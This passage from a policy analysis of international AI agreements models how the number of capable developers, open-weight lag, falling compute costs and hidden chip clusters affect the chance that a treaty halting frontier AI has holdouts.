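| Fixed at GPT-4's original score (125.8) | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Fixed at o1's score (142.3) | 0 | 1 | 7 |
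| Best score of a year earlier | 2 | 8 | 7 |

In December 2024, OpenAI was the only developer at o1's level. Within a year, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot had reached it too. Developers have been much slower to cross the 10^26 compute threshold, with only four or five likely to have done so 22 months after xAI became the first. Better methods explain part of that difference, and so does the spread of reasoning training after o1 showed that it worked.

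The relative count barely changed between 2024 and 2025, but it had jumped from two to eight the year before, so it isn't always stable. All the counts are minimums, because the table has no recent models from Z.ai or ByteDance. Small differences are unreliable too. DeepSeek-V2 missed the 2024 count by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error of several points in each direction.

Which developers are on the list matters more than how many. Three of the seven developers at the end of 2025 were Chinese, but the four or five with enough compute to be near the leader were all American. Meta had about a million H100 equivalents, but its best model in the table scored only 132.7. DeepSeek and Moonshot had far less compute and scored more than eleven points higher. A negotiator who chose developers by their compute would have invited Meta and left out DeepSeek and Moonshot.

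### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all reached o1's level with models whose weights anyone can download. An open model's gap with closed models can be measured as the time since a closed model first scored at least as high as it did. These are the main open-weight records in Epoch AI's table since July 2024.

| Open-weight model | Released | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag in months |
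|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 127.7 | GPT-4o | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 130.8 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 141.7 | o1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | July 2025 | 145.3 | o3 | 3.3 |

The average lag is a little under four months, though each figure is rough. The last model's lag ranges from about six weeks to about seven months across the confidence interval for its score.

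Measuring the gap only on days when an open model sets a new record also makes open models look closer than they usually are, because the gap shrinks when a strong open model appears and then grows until the next one. By mid-December 2025, eight months after OpenAI released o3, no open-weight model in the table had beaten July's Qwen3 model. Epoch AI's more recent comparison for cyber tasks put GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind closed models in October 2026, which falls within the same range.

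With a lag of this size, the number of developers a relative threshold covers depends heavily on how far behind the frontier it allows them to be. In mid-December 2025, a rule covering every developer that had matched the best model of a year earlier would have included seven, three of which had published the weights of models that met it. A six-month rule would have required matching o3-pro's score of 148.8. Only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had done that, and none of them had published the weights of a model that good.

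## What each definition implies for forecasts of holdouts

An agreement can fail if one capable developer is missing, so it matters whether a rule covers three developers or seven. Getting seven signatures is harder than getting three, even if every developer is equally willing to sign. A simple probability model shows roughly how much harder.

### The chance that at least one developer stays out

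Suppose n developers can build the models that an agreement restricts, and each independently stays out with probability p. Each one signs with probability 1 − p, so all of them sign with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

Chance of at least one holdout = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance that each developer stays out | 5 developers | 12 developers | 50 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 22% | 64% |
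| 5% | 23% | 46% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | 72% | Over 99% |

The upper estimate is that five developers were above 10^26 FLOP, or within a factor of ten of the largest run, in late 2026. Twelve had passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. A guess is that fifty could reach a level that had become fairly cheap.

If each developer has a 5% chance (p) of staying out, raising the number of developers (n) from five to fifty raises the chance of at least one holdout from 23% to 92%. With five developers, raising p from 2% to 10% raises that chance only from 10% to 41%, and p would have to be 40% for it to reach 92%. The definition of "capable" can therefore affect the forecast more than uncertainty about p does, but only if the plausible range for p is fairly narrow. When p is small, the result depends mainly on n × p, so a tenfold error in p affects the forecast about as much as a tenfold error in n.

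There is little evidence about p, and the 5% is purely illustrative. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models developers will build, as does Epoch AI, but these forecasts don't cover how many developers would refuse to sign. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, discusses countries that stay outside in *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (2025) but doesn't estimate how many there would be.

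The holdout rate for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, depends on which countries are counted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and that North Korea joined and later left. These four holdouts are 2% of the world's roughly 195 countries but 44% of the nine that have nuclear weapons. The 2% figure includes many countries that could never have built a bomb, while the 44% figure leaves out countries such as Germany and Japan, which probably could have built one and joined the treaty instead. A looser definition of "capable" may similarly add AI developers with little reason to refuse, so that n rises while the average p falls.

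### Companies influence one another, and governments bind them

Developers wouldn't decide independently. Suppose relations between the major powers are equally likely to be good or bad, and each developer stays out with probability 1% if they are good and 9% if they are bad. The average is still 5%. With five developers, the chance of at least one holdout falls only slightly, from 23% under independence to 21%. With fifty, it falls from 92% to 69%. If all the developers always made the same choice, the chance would be 5% however many there were.

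Linked decisions therefore make the number of developers matter less, but they make holdouts come in groups. In the bad case above, an average of 4.5 of the fifty developers would stay out. MIRI expects reluctance to spread, because a responsible company won't want to compete with one that has escaped the rules. A company that refuses only after another has refused doesn't affect the chance of a first holdout, but it does add another developer that might publish its model. So in the formula, p should be the chance that a developer refuses when no other developer has.

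Newcomers may also be more or less likely than leaders to stay out. If five leaders each have a 2% chance of staying out and seven newcomers each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one holdout is 10% among the leaders alone and 57% among all twelve. If each newcomer's chance is 1% instead, the figure for all twelve is 16%. Either assumption is defensible. The higher one fits MIRI's worry that the most reckless developers will keep racing while the careful ones stop. The lower one is plausible because newcomers depend more on chips and cloud services that signatories control, and because leaders have more to lose from a halt.

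The biggest correction is to apply p to governments instead of developers, because governments sign treaties. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires each government to stop every company in its jurisdiction from training above the limit. The next table keeps p at 5% and applies it first to developers and then to governments.

| Definition | Developers | Chance of a holdout | Governments | Chance of a holdout |
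|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP, or a tenth of the largest run, late 2026 | 5 | 23% | 1 | 5% |
| At o1's capability level, December 2025 | 7 | 30% | 2 | 10% |
| Above 10^25 FLOP, late 2026 | 13 | 49% | 4 | 19% |

A government's chance of refusing may differ from a company's, and if a government refuses, none of its developers are bound. The 5% in the top row is the chance that the United States refuses, which would leave all five leading developers unbound. Governments also don't fully control their companies. MIRI warns that researchers could move abroad and that signatories could secretly work with countries outside the agreement. If each developer in a signatory country had a 1% chance of escaping its government's control, the chances in the last column would rise to 10% in the top row and 29% in the bottom row.

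### Which count answers which question

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts about 98 statements. They generally agreed that different types of threshold should serve different purposes, but disagreed about the role of training compute. Forecasts of holdouts also need different definitions for different purposes, because two agreements that both "limit frontier AI" may depend on different developers.

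If the aim is to stop anyone from building something more capable than today's best models, the relevant developers are those that could soon overtake the leaders, so a relative count is the right starting point. Measured by compute, that count includes four or five developers in late 2026, but a negotiator should add developers with less compute and unusually good methods. Negotiators can leave a company that will need six years to match today's leader for a later round of talks.

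If the aim is to keep a particular ability from becoming available, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the relevant developers are all those that could reach that ability while the agreement lasts. The definition should therefore use a fixed capability level, which a falling compute threshold can roughly approximate.

Suppose o1's capability level had been the dangerous one. Only OpenAI had reached it in December 2024, but six more developers had reached it a year later. With p at 5%, the chance of a holdout would have risen from 5% to 30% in twelve months, although no developer had become less willing to sign. A forecast for this kind of agreement therefore has to use the number of capable developers expected by the agreement's last year, because the number on signing day will usually be too low.

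### What happens to followers when the leaders stop

Relative counts stay small in the published forecasts because the largest training run keeps growing. Once an agreed halt stops that growth, a relative threshold of a tenth of the largest run becomes a fixed number of operations.

In the invented example of six developers, suppose A, B and C sign an agreement after year 1 and stop increasing their compute. D, E and F do not sign and keep increasing theirs fourfold a year. Compute is again in units of 10^25 FLOP.

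| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| One tenth of the largest run | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Developers above that line | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Developers above it if nobody had stopped | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

By year 3, D and E have matched A's last run. In year 4, they overtake it and start a new race, which pushes B and C below the line. A forecaster who used the steady count of three to predict how many developers could undermine the halt would have missed all three that did undermine it.

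Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years. A forecast that the leading group will stay small for a decade therefore assumes that the leaders keep racing, which the agreement would stop.

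Followers might not keep their old pace after a halt, though. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill and less valuable methods to steal. This is a good reason to doubt that D and E would keep growing fourfold a year in capability. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they would catch up to the frozen level, because the leaders' existing models and methods would still be there to copy. The leaders would also stop buying chips for ever larger runs, which could leave more chips for everyone else.

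The same problem arises in a halt with several stages. According to Kaplan, OpenAI's Pachocki has suggested that companies adopt common limits and that each company cross a limit only after reaching some milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Each stage then has a fixed limit, and the number of developers near that limit grows for as long as the milestone takes to reach.

### How quickly the frozen level gets cheaper

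Suppose an agreement freezes the frontier at GPT-6 Astra's level. Renting the chips for a run of that size costs roughly $1 billion to $2 billion, and the table starts from the lower figure. If computing gets cheaper by a factor h each year and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor e, the cost after t years is:

$1 billion / (h × e)^t

| What continues after the freeze | Cost after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
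|---|---|---|---|
| Chips 1.3-fold cheaper a year, methods 1.8-fold better | $430 million | $78 million | $14 million |
| Chips 1.3-fold cheaper, methods 3-fold better | $260 million | $17 million | $1.1 million |
| Chips 1.3-fold cheaper, methods 5.3-fold better | $150 million | $3.1 million | $64,000 |
| Methods 3-fold better, chips no cheaper | $330 million | $37 million | $4.1 million |
| Chips 1.3-fold cheaper, methods no better | $770 million | $460 million | $270 million |
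| Neither | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

These figures cover only the final run, and a newcomer would also have to pay for research. Even so, under the middle assumptions, a run that only a handful of companies could afford in 2026 would be affordable for a well-funded start-up by 2029. A compute limit would have to fall from 10^27 to about 4×10^24 FLOP in five years just to hold capability at the frozen level.

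Improvement could also be faster than in any row of the table. In a technical post from December 2025, MIRI argued that catch-up progress, the yearly reduction in the compute followers need to match an existing model, might be as high as 60-fold. At that rate, the cost would drop to about $13 million after one year. According to IT之家, Anthropic's McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger.

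Limiting research keeps the price of the frozen level much higher than limiting chips does. After five years, the frozen level costs $270 million if research stops and $4.1 million if only the fall in chip prices stops. But a treaty can also make chips hard to get at any price. Scher and colleagues propose that nobody be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to do 10^24 operations, so matching GPT-6 Astra's 10^27 would take about 2,000 years. If methods kept improving threefold a year, however, the compute needed would fall to 10^24 after 6.3 years. A two-year run could then match GPT-6 Astra, provided the chips had enough memory for the model. The chip limit would have delayed a match by about eight years instead of 2,000, so the two kinds of limit depend heavily on each other.

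### Where proposed agreements draw the line

Most proposals set a fixed compute threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposes a treaty whose main provision bans developing AI above an agreed amount of compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which reviews proposals made since 2023, also recommends a treaty with a compute threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* goes further and proposes refusing advanced chips to any country without a certified system for regulating frontier AI. That would restrict a follower years before it reached the frontier.

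MIRI's agreement sets the lowest thresholds. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Developers could go on using older, larger models but couldn't add more than 10^23 FLOP of training to any of them. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the threshold is so far below the frontier. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, so the team prefers to leave a wide margin. The team also expects an agreement to take a year or two to come into force, and by then training with 10^24 operations will produce a better model than it does now. They would rather limit capability directly but use compute because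 inspectors can check it in advance.

A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million, according to MIRI. Thousands of organisations could pay that, so a count of capable developers is almost useless. With 1,000 developers, even a 0.5% chance that each refuses would make at least one holdout more than 99% likely. MIRI proposes to make refusal ineffective. Countries outside the agreement would get no AI chips or chip-making equipment, and would face sanctions and, in the end, sabotage if they pursued superintelligence. Members would get access to shared computing clusters for approved uses.

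If each of n developers refuses with probability p, and a developer that refuses has a probability s of building the forbidden model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p × s)^n. With p at 5% and s at 20%, that chance is 5% for five developers, 11% for twelve and 39% for fifty. Dividing s by five lowers the chance as much as dividing p by five, and it may be easier, because the supply chain for advanced chips runs through a few companies in a few countries.

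Algorithmic progress would raise s every year. Scher and colleagues note that if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, so does the size of the chip cluster inspectors have to monitor. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. They would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. They think perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for interviews and whistleblowers to reveal most violations. That may be optimistic, since hiding an idea is much easier than hiding a data center. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

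*AI 2040*, which describes the AI Futures Project's Plan A, treats followers very differently. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier. The plan deliberately increases the number of frontier-capable developers, so a forecast that the number will stay at four or five would be wrong if the plan worked. Most of those companies would be inside the agreement and under inspection, so the holdouts to worry about would be secret projects.

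The discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post from the group, quotes the group's estimate for such a project. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could, without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, have between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute when the deal started (80% interval). A commenter gives the median as 1.5 million H100 equivalents. The project would be tiny in relative terms, but in absolute terms it would have almost as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, it could do 10^27 operations in about eight days.

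Plan A aims to keep the legal frontier ahead of any secret one. Because a hidden project can copy published algorithms but not chips, the plan limits algorithmic progress and lets legal developers improve mainly by adding compute. Critics object that this builds up an enormous stock of chips that companies could quickly turn to forbidden research if the deal collapsed. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, one supporter of a stricter version guesses, without giving a calculation, that heavy limits on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years on their own.

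The group's more immediate proposals apply only to companies. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of its compute that a company can spend on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI research by about a year, and they argue that governments should use that time to negotiate something more durable. A longer version with the same title (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has an appendix on limiting the rules to frontier companies.

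A cap that applied only to leading companies could let an exempt follower do more research than they do. In Dean and Larsen's example, the cap cuts the share of a company's compute spent on capabilities research from 64% to 15%. An exempt rival still spending 64% could then do as much research with less than a quarter of the company's chips. SpaceXAI had 35% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. If the cap applied to OpenAI but not to SpaceXAI, and both otherwise divided their compute as in the example, SpaceXAI would have about 1.5 times as much for research. A rule for leading companies only would have to add followers before they caught up, and a list fixed at the start would soon be out of date.

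### Whether unmonitored chips are already enough

On December 5, 2026, the day after Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, backslashN asked on LessWrong whether the news had undermined these plans. Under Plan A, publishing algorithms is safe only if inspectors watch every cluster big enough to use them. If strong models need less compute than Plan A assumes, unmonitored chips could become dangerous soon, or might be dangerous already. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A had modeled, so a pause couldn't last as long.

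Based on Scher and colleagues' figures, doing 10^26 operations in a year would take roughly 3,200 H100s, which would cost around $100 million. They think inspectors could find a data center with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about one with 1,000, and think inspectors would struggle to find one with fewer than 100. A cluster of 3,200 is in the uncertain range. If methods became three times as efficient each year, about 1,100 chips could do the same job after one year and about 360 after two.

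A government with Plan A's median secret project could do 10^26 operations in less than a day, while someone with 16 H100s would need 200 years. The government's hidden compute would already be enough to match most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Its main obstacle would be learning Anthropic's methods, and Plan A's publication rule would make that easier.

Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pre-training run, which the company has delayed until January 2027, would take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP. If only a model trained with that much compute is dangerous, a hidden cluster of 3,200 H100s would need 15 years to train one with today's methods. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the cluster's owner could wait about two and a half years and then train an equivalent model in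 one year.
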